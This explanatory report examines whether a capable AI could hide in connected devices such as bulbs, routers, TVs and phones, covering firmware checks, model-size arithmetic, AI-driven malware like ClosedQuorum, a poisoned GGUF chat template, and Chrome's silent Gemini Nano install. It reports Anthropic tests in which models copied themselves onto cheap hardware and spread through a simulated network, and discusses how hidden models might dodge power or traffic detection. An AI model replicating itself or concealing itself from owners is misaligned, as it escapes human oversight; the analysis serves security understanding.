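# Could a capable AI be hidden in ordinary consumer devices, and would firmware checks reveal it?

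## What runs inside a connected device, and what hiding an AI there would mean

A connected device is a product with a small computer and a network connection inside it, such as a television, a router or a tablet. Many kettles, bulbs and door locks are now connected devices too. Firmware is the software stored in such a device that starts it and runs its hardware. *A Large-Scale Analysis of the Security of Embedded Firmwares* says the word originally referred to microcode that sat somewhere between a processor's hardware and its software, but that people now use it for any software inside a hardware device. In that broad sense, it includes the whole system image of a television or tablet, which contains the operating system and everything the maker installed with it.

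Owners ordinarily cannot read the firmware in their devices. It comes as compiled code, which is instructions for a processor rather than the text programmers wrote, and makers rarely publish all of the source. People have worried for decades about what such code might conceal, and language models give them a new reason to worry. These are AI programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Some are now small enough for consumer hardware. A household device might contain such a model, or a small program acting for one, without anyone noticing, and it is not obvious which of the usual firmware checks would reveal it.

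### The parts, and the firms behind the code

The processor in a connected device carries out instructions. Working memory holds the code and data in use and loses them when the power goes off. Flash storage keeps its contents without power, so it holds the firmware. A radio module handles Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and it often has its own processor and firmware, which the main processor's software may be unable to inspect. Televisions and routers have a good deal of processing power, memory and storage. A kettle or a bulb usually has just a microcontroller, a small, cheap chip that combines a processor and memory, and sometimes the radio too.

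One such chip, the ESP32 from the Chinese firm Espressif, is in over a billion devices, according to iPhone in Canada's *Hidden Commands in Bluetooth Chip Expose Over a Billion Devices* (2025). Researchers at Tarlogic Security found 29 undocumented commands in it, which an attacker could potentially use to manipulate a device's memory or impersonate another device. They first called this a backdoor, meaning hidden code that gives someone access or control the owner has not granted, but later conceded that the description may mislead, according to BetaNews' *Attackers can use undocumented commands to hijack Chinese-made Bluetooth chips*. Jackson, in *Billions of Devices at Risk of Hacking Due to Hidden Commands*, thought the commands were probably debugging instructions left exposed by mistake, which seems the likelier explanation. Even so, a very common part had functions missing from its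 public documentation, and the brands that built products around it presumably did not know about them.

Several firms contribute to the firmware of a cheap device. The chip maker supplies drivers and a starter version of the operating system, some of it only in compiled form. A software supplier adapts that package and adds components such as the update program or the app store. A contract manufacturer assembles the hardware and writes the finished firmware image into flash memory on the production line. The brand that sells the device may have written very little of what runs inside. Each firm can add code, and the firms further down the line receive some of that code as files they cannot easily read.

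### Hashes, signatures and updates

Most firmware checks use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a value beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in the usual text encoding. A television's entire system image produces a value of the same length. Checking a file's hash is useful only to someone who already has a trustworthy hash to compare it with.

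A digital signature supplies that trust. In practice, the maker hashes the file and uses a private key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then use the signature to check who approved the file and that it is unaltered.

An over-the-air update uses both a hash and a signature. Suppose a brand's server offers new firmware to a television. The television downloads the file, computes its hash, and checks the signature with a public key that the factory stored in the device. If the check passes, the television writes the new firmware to flash memory and restarts. If somebody changed even one bit of the file in transit, the hash no longer matches and the television discards the file. Secure boot extends this kind of check to every start-up.

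The arrangement depends on the private key staying secret. The security firm Forescout found that several devices from TP-Link, a maker of networking equipment, shared one private key that controlled both firmware signing and root access, which is full control of the system. Anyone who stole that key could do a great deal of damage across the devices that share it.

Even when a maker protects its signing keys well, a valid signature shows only who approved a file, and an approved file can still do harm. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an example from ordinary office computers. A recipe-finding application called Recipe Lister carried a code-signing certificate issued to a company named Global Tech Allies, and contained a backdoor. It turned up in more than 50 organisations.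 The signature at first made the file look legitimate to automated scanners. It was detected because almost nothing else in those organisations came from the same signer and because its contents looked packed or encrypted. A computer can check mathematically that code is what the maker signed, but somebody has to study the code or watch what it does to find out whether it is harmless.

### An AI model as a file

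An AI model is stored as a file that consists mostly of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A separate program, the runtime, loads the weights into working memory and does the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. A device needs both the weights and the runtime to run its own model.

A model's size makes it awkward to hide. A model with 26 billion weights takes up 52 GB if each weight is stored in 16 bits. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality, reduces this to 13 GB at four bits each, which is still a very large file for household electronics.

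A large model file also has room for other things. People who run models on their own machines usually share them as GGUF files, which contain the weights and a chat template that the runtime applies to every prompt. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers put conventional malware, a Windows remote-control program, after the end of the weights, where it did nothing. They later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. Anyone who examined the template before that change would have found no such instruction in it.

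### Three things "an AI in the device" could mean

Many appliances already contain limited AI. Samsung's 2025 televisions, for example, recognise a barking dog or a crying baby with AI that runs on the set itself. Such a sound detector cannot plan, write code or hold a conversation. A capable model in practice means a language model, and hiding one in a device could mean three quite different arrangements.

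Hiding an AI in a device could mean storing and running the whole model there. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of the AI company Anthropic tested whether cheap hardware could do this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (another word for weights) across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory each. No single box could have held the model. The 15 boxes together ran it at less than half a token per second, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. A token is a word or part of one, so a hundred-token reply would take more than three minutes.

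That is slow, though a program working in secret may not need to be fast. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) also tested whether a model could install itself. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. A larger one, GLM-5.2, spread through a small simulated network from start to finish. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the test machines required no login and that the researchers had told the programs to spread. His objection weakens the case that a model would get into real devices on its own, but the hardware could still run the model if something else put it there.

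A thin client is a small program on a device that sends queries to an AI model running elsewhere. It needs a few kilobytes and a network connection, and the remote model can be as large as its operator likes. Malware of this type exists for ordinary computers. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) describes ClosedQuorum, a Windows program that the security group Cisco Talos analysed. ClosedQuorum queries up to four commercial AI services in turn about what to do next, whereas ordinary malware takes commands from a server that the attacker controls. The options come from a short fixed list, such as stealing passwords or making sure the program survives a restart. ClosedQuorum counts the services' answers as votes and carries out the winning option, using the answer from DeepSeek's model to break any tie. If no service answers, it waits and tries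 again.

Cisco Talos has not seen ClosedQuorum in a real attack, but Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Russian military hackers used PromptSteal against Ukrainian targets. PromptSteal relied on an open model hosted on Hugging Face. Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that it posed as an image generator while fetching its commands in the background.

A thin client's network traffic is the thing most likely to reveal it, but how easily depends on the device. Thousands of legitimate programs contact the same AI services as ClosedQuorum every day, so Talos recommends looking for odd combinations of behaviour rather than blocking addresses. A light bulb has no good reason to contact one of those services, though a television with a voice assistant might. However, a thin client in a bulb could send its requests through the manufacturer's own server, which would make it look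 like any other bulb.

A **dormant loader** is a program that could later fetch a model, or a connection to one, for a device that has neither. *aill be watching you*, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes this mechanism in a Wyze V3 home camera. The camera's specifications did not mention on-device AI, but HiddenLayer's researchers found AI files on it and a program called "sinker" that had downloaded them. When they emptied the folder and ran the program again, it fetched a list of files from the manufacturer, then an address for each file, then the files themselves, including the library that does the model's arithmetic. This was image-recognition software from the camera's own maker, with no language model involved and no sign of ill intent, but it gave the camera AI functions that a buyer would not have expected from the specifications.

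A loader is the hardest of these to identify by inspection, because nearly every connected device already has a legitimate one, the program that installs updates. An examiner can establish that this program downloads and runs files, but can't inspect future downloads because they aren't on the device yet.

### When the code gets in, and who fails to notice

Hidden code can enter firmware during development, before the brand signs it. It may come in a chip maker's driver package or a supplier's library, or someone at the brand may add it. The brand then signs the firmware with the hidden code inside, so every later signature check passes. The Keenadu backdoor, for example, reached tablets inside correctly signed firmware. A malicious official update also passes these checks, even though it arrives after the sale, because the code was added before signing.

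A distributor, a reseller or someone who intercepts the parcel can also rewrite the flash storage after the device leaves the factory. The brand's own copy of the firmware stays clean, so an audit at headquarters would find nothing. Signature checks are most useful here, provided the device enforces them, because the intruder does not have the brand's key. Tampering at either of these stages is a supply-chain compromise, meaning interference with a product or its components before it reaches the buyer or through its official updates.

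After a device is sold, attackers can break into it over the network. Stanciuc notes that the Kimwolf botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control, included more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. The Anthropic researchers estimate that a network of that size would have roughly the computing power of 40 high-end Nvidia chips, much less than a data centre has.

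Owners also add code by installing apps. The security researcher buchodi (2026), in *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node*, took apart a software component from the data-collection company Bright Data. App developers build it into their products, and with the user's consent it turns a phone or television into a relay that lets Bright Data's customers collect web pages through a home internet connection. Many of those customers want the pages for training AI. Samsung and LG have since promised to remove such apps from their television stores, according to TechRadar's *Samsung and LG promise to remove malicious 'botnet' apps*, which cites a claim that more than 40% of apps for LG's system contained the code. In this case no AI model runs on the television and the firmware doesn't change, so a check of only the system image would pass even while the app was relaying traffic.

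The meaning of "unnoticed" also depends on who fails to notice. An owner may miss something the brand knows about, as happened with the Wyze files. If a supplier put it there, the brand may miss it too. The most demanding standard is that even an outside auditor who looks for it can't find it.

A recent dispute over Samsung's televisions shows that an auditor can find suggestively named components that an owner would miss and still be unsure what they do. A researcher known as log4j gained root access to a 2025 set, reported finding counters for barking and crying, and believes the counts go to Samsung's servers. Samsung advertises the sound detection but, as Sharma points out in *No mic?*, does not explicitly tell buyers that it receives the counts, so an owner could know about the feature and miss the reporting. Even with root access, log4j had not traced the process from end to end, and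 Sood (2026) observes in *Researcher raises alarming privacy concerns about Samsung TVs, even those without mics* that the published screenshots do not show whether the set transmitted anything.

### Whether anyone has found one

Four web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no public report of a language model hidden in the firmware of a household appliance. The searches did not cover research preprints.

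The same researcher claims that Samsung's televisions load a neural network, different for each region, to analyse viewing habits. If so, this is an undisclosed AI function, but nothing suggests that it is a language model. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* concerns three backdoor-like implants in router firmware, so hidden code does exist in home equipment, though the headline does not connect it with AI.

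Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI, though a few were just ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines, and existing tools caught all 12. Most of the rest were demonstrations and security tests. That finding may not hold for appliances, because the monitoring covered computers and networks that run Palo Alto's security products, and it ended in June 2025, before Ukraine's government discovered PromptSteal. Hardly anyone monitors a kettle or a television with comparable software, so a model hidden in one would have been much less likely to be counted.

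## How capable a model fits in a light bulb, a router, a television or a games computer

A device can run its own language model only if it has enough memory for the weights and can read them quickly enough. Anyone can use simple arithmetic to estimate which models a product could run, without opening it. These estimates apply to models built like today's. Some people think a very different kind of program could do far more with far less hardware, but this arithmetic can't test that claim.

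### Memory and speed

The formula for the memory that a model's weights take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A well-equipped microcontroller board has about 16 MB of flash, enough for 32 million parameters at 4 bits each. A model with 4 billion parameters needs 2 GB at the same precision.

Real files are slightly larger, because they also contain a scaling factor for each small group of weights. *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026) uses a 4-bit format that averages 4.5 bits per weight with the scaling factors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes about 4.3 bits (0.54 bytes) per weight.

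The runtime also needs working memory. It keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, to avoid recalculating them. For a model that fills a gaming graphics card, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for overheads. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card.

Speed has a similar limit. To produce one token, an ordinary model's runtime has to read every weight from memory, so

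tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. If a cheap television box reads its memory at 8 GB/s, a 2 GB model can write at most 4 tokens a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, reads its memory at about 1,000 GB/s, so the same model could in principle write 500 tokens a second. These are upper limits, and a slow processor may fall well short of them.

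With some designs, the device reads only part of the model for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, which cuts the data read per token from roughly 19 GB to 1.6 GB. The device must still store all 35 billion, because the next token may need different ones. Such designs therefore help a device with plenty of slow memory but do little for one with hardly any memory.

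### Language models on microcontrollers

In July 2026 a developer known as slvDev released a language model with 28.9 million parameters for the ESP32-S3, a microcontroller that costs about $10 and is used in products such as smart plugs. Circuit Digest's *ESP32-S3 Runs a 28.9-Million-Parameter LLM* (2026) puts the previous record on comparable hardware at around 260,000 parameters. The new model takes up 14.9 MB at 4-bit precision and generates 9.88 tokens a second offline, which is faster than most people read.

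*Oído* (2026), which describes a speech recogniser for the same hardware, puts the chip's flash reading speed at 30 to 40 MB/s. Reading the model's full 14.9 MB for every token would therefore limit it to two or three tokens a second. slvDev avoided this limit by putting 25 million of the parameters in a lookup table. The runtime needs only a few rows of the table for each token, about 450 bytes according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*. At start-up the firmware copies the other 3.7 million parameters into 8 MB of external working memory, which is several times faster than flash.

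The model is less capable than its parameter count suggests. In slvDev's own comparison, adding the large table to the same core lowered perplexity from 12.58 to 11.41, a small improvement for so many extra parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. According to its documentation, *esp32-ai-tinystories*, the model continues children's stories with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old and can't answer questions, follow instructions or hold a conversation. slvDev also released a second model, Barista, which answers only questions about espresso.

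Ngo used a more constrained chip, a $25 automotive microcontroller with 4 MB of flash and 512 KB of working memory. It ran a story-writing model with 8.3 million parameters at a little under one token a second. To make the model fit, Ngo cut its vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 14,632 and limited its context to 96 tokens, perhaps 70 words. The processor was the bottleneck here. Each token took about 16.6 million multiplications and 184 million clock cycles, or eleven cycles per multiplication, so faster memory would probably have helped little.

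The main difficulty with a light bulb is limited flash storage. Ngo's complete firmware filled 90% of the flash, and a bulb also has to store its own program and the software for its radio. Many devices keep a second copy of the firmware in case an update fails. The bulb's chip may also have less flash. Ngo gives 512 KB to 4 MB as typical for the microcontrollers used for this kind of work. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports that a 2.7 MB model file, far smaller than slvDev's, overflowed the 2.1 MB available on another popular chip, the RP2040.

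A manufacturer could add more flash to hide a model, and this would cost little. Even with 16 MB, though, the model would only be able to write simple stories for toddlers. The extra flash would also leave physical evidence. When the flash is a separate chip, an engineer who opens the bulb can usually look up its size from the markings, and 16 MB would be odd in a product that needs 2 MB.

Microcontrollers do much better with speech. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) describes a recogniser with 65.7 million parameters that fits in 26.65 MB and runs on the ESP32-P4, a more powerful chip from the same maker. It takes 0.7 seconds to process each second of audio. A PC version of the same program got 4.3% of words wrong on one test and 10.3% on another. Speech synthesis takes even less room. *sanoTTS* (2026) presents a synthesiser with 567,008 parameters that takes about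 a fifth of a second to produce each second of speech on an ESP32-S3, though its speech sounds clearly worse than that of the larger system it learned from.

A small appliance with a microphone could plausibly be used to listen secretly. An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, or some 50 KB of text, which is far easier to send out unnoticed than the audio. A capable model elsewhere could then process the text. Espressif, which makes the ESP32 chips, sells appliance makers language-model features that work in a similar way. Its *ESP Large Language Model (LLM) Solution* advertises them as working "without running the LLM directly on the device".

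### From a router to a gaming computer

The table below applies the memory formula to six kinds of device. The memory figures for routers, televisions and phones are round numbers assumed for current products. The TV box figure is the memory of the boxes used in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. For these four, the calculation assumes that half of the working memory holds the weights, at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and the rest is left for the operating system and the KV cache.

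| Device | Typical memory | Largest model that fits | What models of that size can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (bulb, plug, lock) | Up to 0.5 MB of working memory, sometimes 8 MB more; 0.5 to 16 MB of flash | 1 to 30 million parameters | Continue a very simple story, or handle speech with a specialised model |
| Router | 256 MB to 1 GB | 0.25 to 1 billion | Hold a simple chat, sort text, pick a command from a list; many factual errors |
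| Television | 2 to 4 GB | 2 to 4 billion | Summarise text, answer common questions, write short scripts; unreliable on long tasks |
| Android TV box | 4 GB | About 4 billion | As for the better televisions |
| Phone | 8 to 12 GB | 7 to 11 billion | Match some leading models of 2024 on exams; install software on other machines |
| Gaming PC | 24 to 32 GB on the graphics card | 27 to 40 billion | About match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 of August 2025 |

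The descriptions for routers and televisions are rough, because developers tune models of that size for very different jobs. A model with half a billion parameters can be good at deciding whether a message mentions money but very bad at planning a break-in. The first ability alone might be useful in a hidden program.

The evidence for the phone is better. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a phone with 12 GB of memory. Epoch AI lists it at 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 60% and 74%. Exams measure only part of a model's ability. Zhou and Freeman's 9-billion-parameter model also did practical work, installing models on most of the hardware they tried.

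The weights also need permanent storage. A 2 GB model would take up a quarter of the storage on an 8 GB television, and anyone who compared the free space with the specifications might notice that some was missing. Ordinary computers have much more room, and Google's Chrome browser installed a 4 GB model, Gemini Nano, on users' machines without asking. Running the model on a television would leave less working memory for apps, so menus could become sluggish and streams might restart. A careful designer would avoid this by running the model only while the screen was off.

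A device can run a model larger than its working memory by reading the weights from storage as needed, but this is far slower. A router that read a 2 GB model from flash at 40 MB/s would take 50 seconds per token. slvDev's lookup table avoids this delay only because the chip needs to read very little of it at a time.

### How far small models trail the best ones

A 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that open models small enough to fit on a single top gaming card took 6 to 12 months to match the scores of the best models of any size. The lag averaged 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI cautions that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers sometimes tune small models for particular tests. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this.

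Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests.

The same index allows a rough check on the gaming PC. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026 and small enough for a 32 GB card, scores 144.9, against 144.7 for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher, at 147.3, in April 2025, which puts Qwen 3.5 Flash at least ten months behind the frontier. The margins of error are several points wide, so this result is roughly consistent with the earlier range.

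Neither the four-month figure nor the 6-to-12-month figure shows that a television could run a model from last year. The four-month figure depends on very large models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, which has 397 billion parameters and would need about 214 GB at 4 bits, more than fifty times the memory of a TV box. The 6-to-12-month figure applies to a card with 24 or 32 GB of very fast memory, all of it available to the model.

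Low speed widens the gap further. Many recent models score well because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI notes that their outputs can average 20,000 tokens. An answer of that length takes 83 minutes at 4 tokens a second. The 15 linked TV boxes, which ran at just under half a token a second, would need more than 11 hours. The KV cache also grows as the output gets longer, so a box with 4 GB may run out of memory before the model finishes its reasoning. A hidden model could skip the reasoning, but it would score lower.

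Models small enough for a TV box also perform more unevenly across tests. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, has 4.2 billion parameters. It scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a score the best models had reached about 11 months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, 17 months after Claude 3 Opus scored 70%. A model of this size might therefore lag the best models by under a year or well over one, depending on the test. MMLU-Pro covers more subjects, so it is probably the better guide to how such a model would cope with an unfamiliar home network.

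Small models are becoming more capable, and this trend applies to appliances too. In October 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek's model of May 2025 was only slightly larger and scored 61%. A phone or television has the same amount of memory for its whole life, but the best model that fits in that memory gets better every few months. A device that could run no useful model when it was made might therefore be able to run a quite capable one by the time an update arrives.

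### Whether a much smaller program could be enough

These figures all describe existing models. People who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do intellectual work about as well as a person, also argue about how little hardware it could run on. A sufficiently efficient program would fit in devices that the table rules out.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds one of the more extreme views. He has said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether that would take a hundred years or a thousand. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. A typical home computer in 1995 had 8 or 16 MB of RAM and a processor of around 100 MHz. slvDev's ESP32-S3 board has 8 MB of external RAM and two processor cores at 240 MHz. If Yudkowsky is right about the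 1995 computer, a smart plug might be powerful enough to run AGI.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes these remarks and knows of no written argument for them. His main objection to the 286 is that it can address only 16 MB of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for a program to get by on so little stored knowledge. The same objection applies to a microcontroller with 16 MB of flash. This is a reasonable hunch about how far knowledge can be compressed, and nobody has come close to showing that 16 MB is enough.

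Byrnes is 75% confident that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He allows a few years after such an AI is invented for people to make it efficient. His estimate covers only running the AI, and training it could take much more hardware.

Byrnes treats the human brain as an upper limit on the hardware needed. He starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy on how much computation the brain performs. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and on average each passes on a signal at most once a second. If a computer needs about one operation to imitate each signal, it needs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about what an RTX 4090 can do. Byrnes estimates that everything an adult has learned would compress to 100 billion bits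 or less, around 12 GB. That would fit in the card's memory, and the card could read all of it dozens of times a second.

Each step of Byrnes's estimate is open to dispute. One critic thinks imitating a synapse takes about a thousand operations a second rather than one, because synapses also change as the brain learns. Another, Jacob Cannell, argued that a brain-like AI would need something like a thousand cards, mainly for their memory. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, even though their question set a less demanding standard.

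The memory estimate looks like the weakest part. Byrnes guesses what share of the brain stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, then scales up from the size of a compressed language model. In a 2024 update he discussed raising the total to 100 GB, which would no longer fit on the card, although he wrote that this made little difference to his overall view. The argument also leaves out how anyone would write the program, which Byrnes himself thinks would take important new ideas.

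Cogliati, who has written about how far governments would have to restrict computers to prevent AGI, set the limit lower still. He suggested that AGI could be confidently ruled out only on machines at the level of a home computer from around 1985. That limit is a safety margin, not a claim that AGI would run on anything better. He argued that the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 KB of memory, couldn't hold a person's vocabulary of about 20,000 words without compression, let alone the meanings. That argument works for a Commodore 64 but doesn't exclude a modern microcontroller, since slvDev's model has a vocabulary of more than 25,000 tokens. Cogliati considered the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 MB of memory, "reasonably safe", partly because people have had computers of that power for decades without producing an AGI. This is weak evidence, because for most of that time nobody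 knew how to build even a modest language model.

People who doubt that AI could hide like a computer virus usually point to the size of current models. A virus is often a few megabytes or less. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 is about 400 GB, so it would take hours to download at home and would not fit on many laptops. Future models will be even harder to hide if they are larger, as some past estimates suggested. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) suggested that AGI might take 10 to 100 trillion parameters, or 5 to 50 TB at 4 bits.

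This argument is right about the strongest open models and any household appliance. It is less convincing as a prediction, because the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability has been falling fast. Epoch AI lists the GPT-4 of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters and 31% on GPQA-Diamond. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's small model scored almost twice as much with about one two-hundredth of the parameters. GPT-4 probably stored many more facts, so the comparison makes the small model look better than it is, but a model small enough to hide in a phone can now be useful. The argument also does not apply to a thin client, which connects to a model running elsewhere.

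In 2026, an inspector can rule out a general-purpose chat model on a device with only 16 MB of flash, because even a very small one, with around 135 million parameters, takes up about 70 MB at 4 bits per parameter. The inspector can't use storage size to rule out a program that nobody has invented. There is no sign from existing tiny models that such a program is close, though Yudkowsky's estimate of centuries of work assumes human researchers, and AI systems might need much less time.

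### Power and heat

A running model uses electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, but in a small appliance the amounts are tiny. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* measured a small neural network on an ESP32-S3 at 35.9 millijoules per run, 15.3 more than the idle board would have used in the same time, so the board drew about 1.7 times its idle power while the network was running. That network was not a language model, and slvDev's language model comes with no comparable measurement. Interfaze's *An $8 chip just ran a 28.9M-parameter LLM* says only that it draws tens of milliamps. At 3.3 volts, 50 milliamps would be about a sixth of a watt.

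A lit LED bulb uses around 9 watts, so a sixth of a watt would add about 2%, too little to feel by touching the bulb or to notice on an electricity bill. The extra draw is easier to detect when the light is off and the bulb is only listening for commands, because the total may then be a few tenths of a watt. Many plug-in meters are inaccurate at that level, but an engineer with a proper current probe would see the difference easily.

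Owners are more likely to notice a hidden model in a larger device. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model adds 3 watts to a television's power use. While the set is on and drawing 100 watts, the normal variation between bright and dark scenes would hide the increase. In standby the set may draw only a watt or so, and a cheap meter would show it drawing several times its normal power. In a phone, the same 3 watts would empty a typical 15 watt-hour battery in five hours and make the case warm, which most owners would notice within a day. A gaming card can draw more than 400 watts at full load, and the owner would probably hear its fans before noticing the power use.

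The hidden program's designer could avoid most of this by running it for a few minutes a day, or only while the device was already busy. An investigator could then record the power over several weeks and compare it with a second unit of the same product. That works well if someone tampered with a single device, but if the maker's signed firmware contains the model, every unit will draw the same extra power and there will be no clean one for comparison. In either case, a thin client would barely show up in the power readings, because occasionally sending a few kilobytes of text takes no more power than the device's ordinary network traffic.

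## Gemini Nano in Chrome: a 4 GB model installed without asking

Google's Chrome browser has installed a language model on many people's desktop computers without asking them. The model, Gemini Nano, is a small relative of the Gemini models that Google runs in its data centres. Its weights are in a file of about 4 GB named weights.bin, in a folder named OptGuideOnDeviceModel inside the user's Chrome profile. Google delivered the model through Chrome, which owners already trusted to update itself.

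### How the file arrived

Google has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. The model drafts text for a feature called "Help me write", checks web pages for signs of a scam, and handles requests from websites, such as summarising an article. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), a guide for web developers, explains that the download normally starts when a website first makes such a request. Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the computer's speed. Depending on the result, it downloads a version with about 4 billion parameters, one with about 2 billion, or nothing. The download continues in the background even if the user closes the tab that started it.

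Weaker computers don't get the model. In May 2025, Google (2024) listed the requirements for developers as 22 GB of free disk space, an unmetered connection, and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with at least four processor cores. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reports that the disk requirement was still about 20 GB in August 2026, although the installed files take up only about 4 GB.

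Some people noticed the file long before it became news. In February 2025, Camden (2025) asked in *Checking storage use* about the space that Chrome's models take up. Thomas Steiner, a Google engineer, replied on a public mailing list with the exact location of weights.bin in a test version of Chrome. He added that he usually searched his profile for files larger than 1 GB.

Removing the file was harder. In October 2025, a user reported in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (vvanglro hulk, 2025) that the file came back after they turned off every Gemini Nano setting and deleted the folder. Steiner answered that a website must have requested the model and that users could not disable this. The user objected that none of the sites they visited had AI features. Steiner then said that scam detection had recently started using the model too, and that he knew of no way to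 turn that off.

### Hanff's test, and other people's attempts to repeat it

The case became widely known in May 2026 through *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post on Alexander Hanff's blog, That Privacy Guy. Quartz describes Hanff as a Swedish computer scientist and lawyer.

Hanff found the file by accident. On 23 April he had created a Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy survey of 100 websites. A program opened each site, waited five minutes and moved on, and nobody typed or clicked anything in that profile. Six days later, while tidying up, he ran a standard command that shows how much space a folder uses and found 4 GB of model weights.

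Hanff then checked when the weights had arrived. macOS keeps its own log of files that programs create, change or delete, and he says Chrome cannot edit it. According to this log, Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38 on 24 April. At 16:47 it unpacked the weights, along with a list of revoked security certificates and other routine browser data. It moved the weights to their final location at 16:53, 14 minutes and 28 seconds after creating the folder. Chrome's own records listed the same model version as the log. They also showed that Chrome had measured the Mac's graphics memory and tried once to validate the model. Hanff takes this to mean that Chrome ran the model.

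This is good evidence that the download needed no action by a person, but it is less clear what triggered it. The survey program was loading websites the whole time, and one of them may have requested the model. According to Google's guide, a website can also start a download in a new profile just by checking whether the model is available, if scam detection is active. Hanff points instead to a setting named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which he found enabled in the profile. All three would look the same to the owner, who would see no prompt.

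Other checks gave mixed results. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes a reporter finding the file on a Mac, deleting its folder, and seeing it return several minutes later. The file was missing from a second Mac and from a colleague's laptop, but it appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148. *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome*, from the German technology site heise online, reports that its journalists did not find the file on any of their available test systems with Chrome 148.

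These results are compatible, because whether a computer gets the model depends on its hardware, its free space, the websites it visits and which features Google has switched on for it. But this variation is a problem for anyone inspecting software on behalf of the public. An experienced examiner can correctly report that several machines don't have the model, while another machine running the same version of the program may have it.

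Nobody outside Google knows how many computers received the model. Hanff estimated the emissions from one round of downloads to 100 million, 500 million and a billion computers, figures he chose as illustrations. For 500 million, he got 30,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 60 grams per computer. Heise online thought the alarm was exaggerated, since streaming a film transfers about as much data.

### Google's reply

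Google did not dispute that Chrome downloads the model. In a statement to Android Authority (*Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026) and other outlets, it argued that the model protects users from scams and serves developers without sending people's data to the cloud. It added that Chrome removes the model when a computer runs short of resources, and that in February 2026 it began rolling out a switch that deletes the model and stops further downloads. Shah (2026), in *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash*, reports that Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome at Google, publicly defended on-device AI as vital to the browser's security.

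There is a reasonable argument for installing the model without asking. A browser that checks for scams on the user's own computer can examine a suspicious page without uploading all of it. In 2025, Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* presented this as extra protection for people using Chrome's highest security setting, and said it could catch scams nobody had seen before. A security feature also works best if it is ready before the user encounters a scam, which is hard to ensure if Chrome waits for the user to request a 4 GB download.

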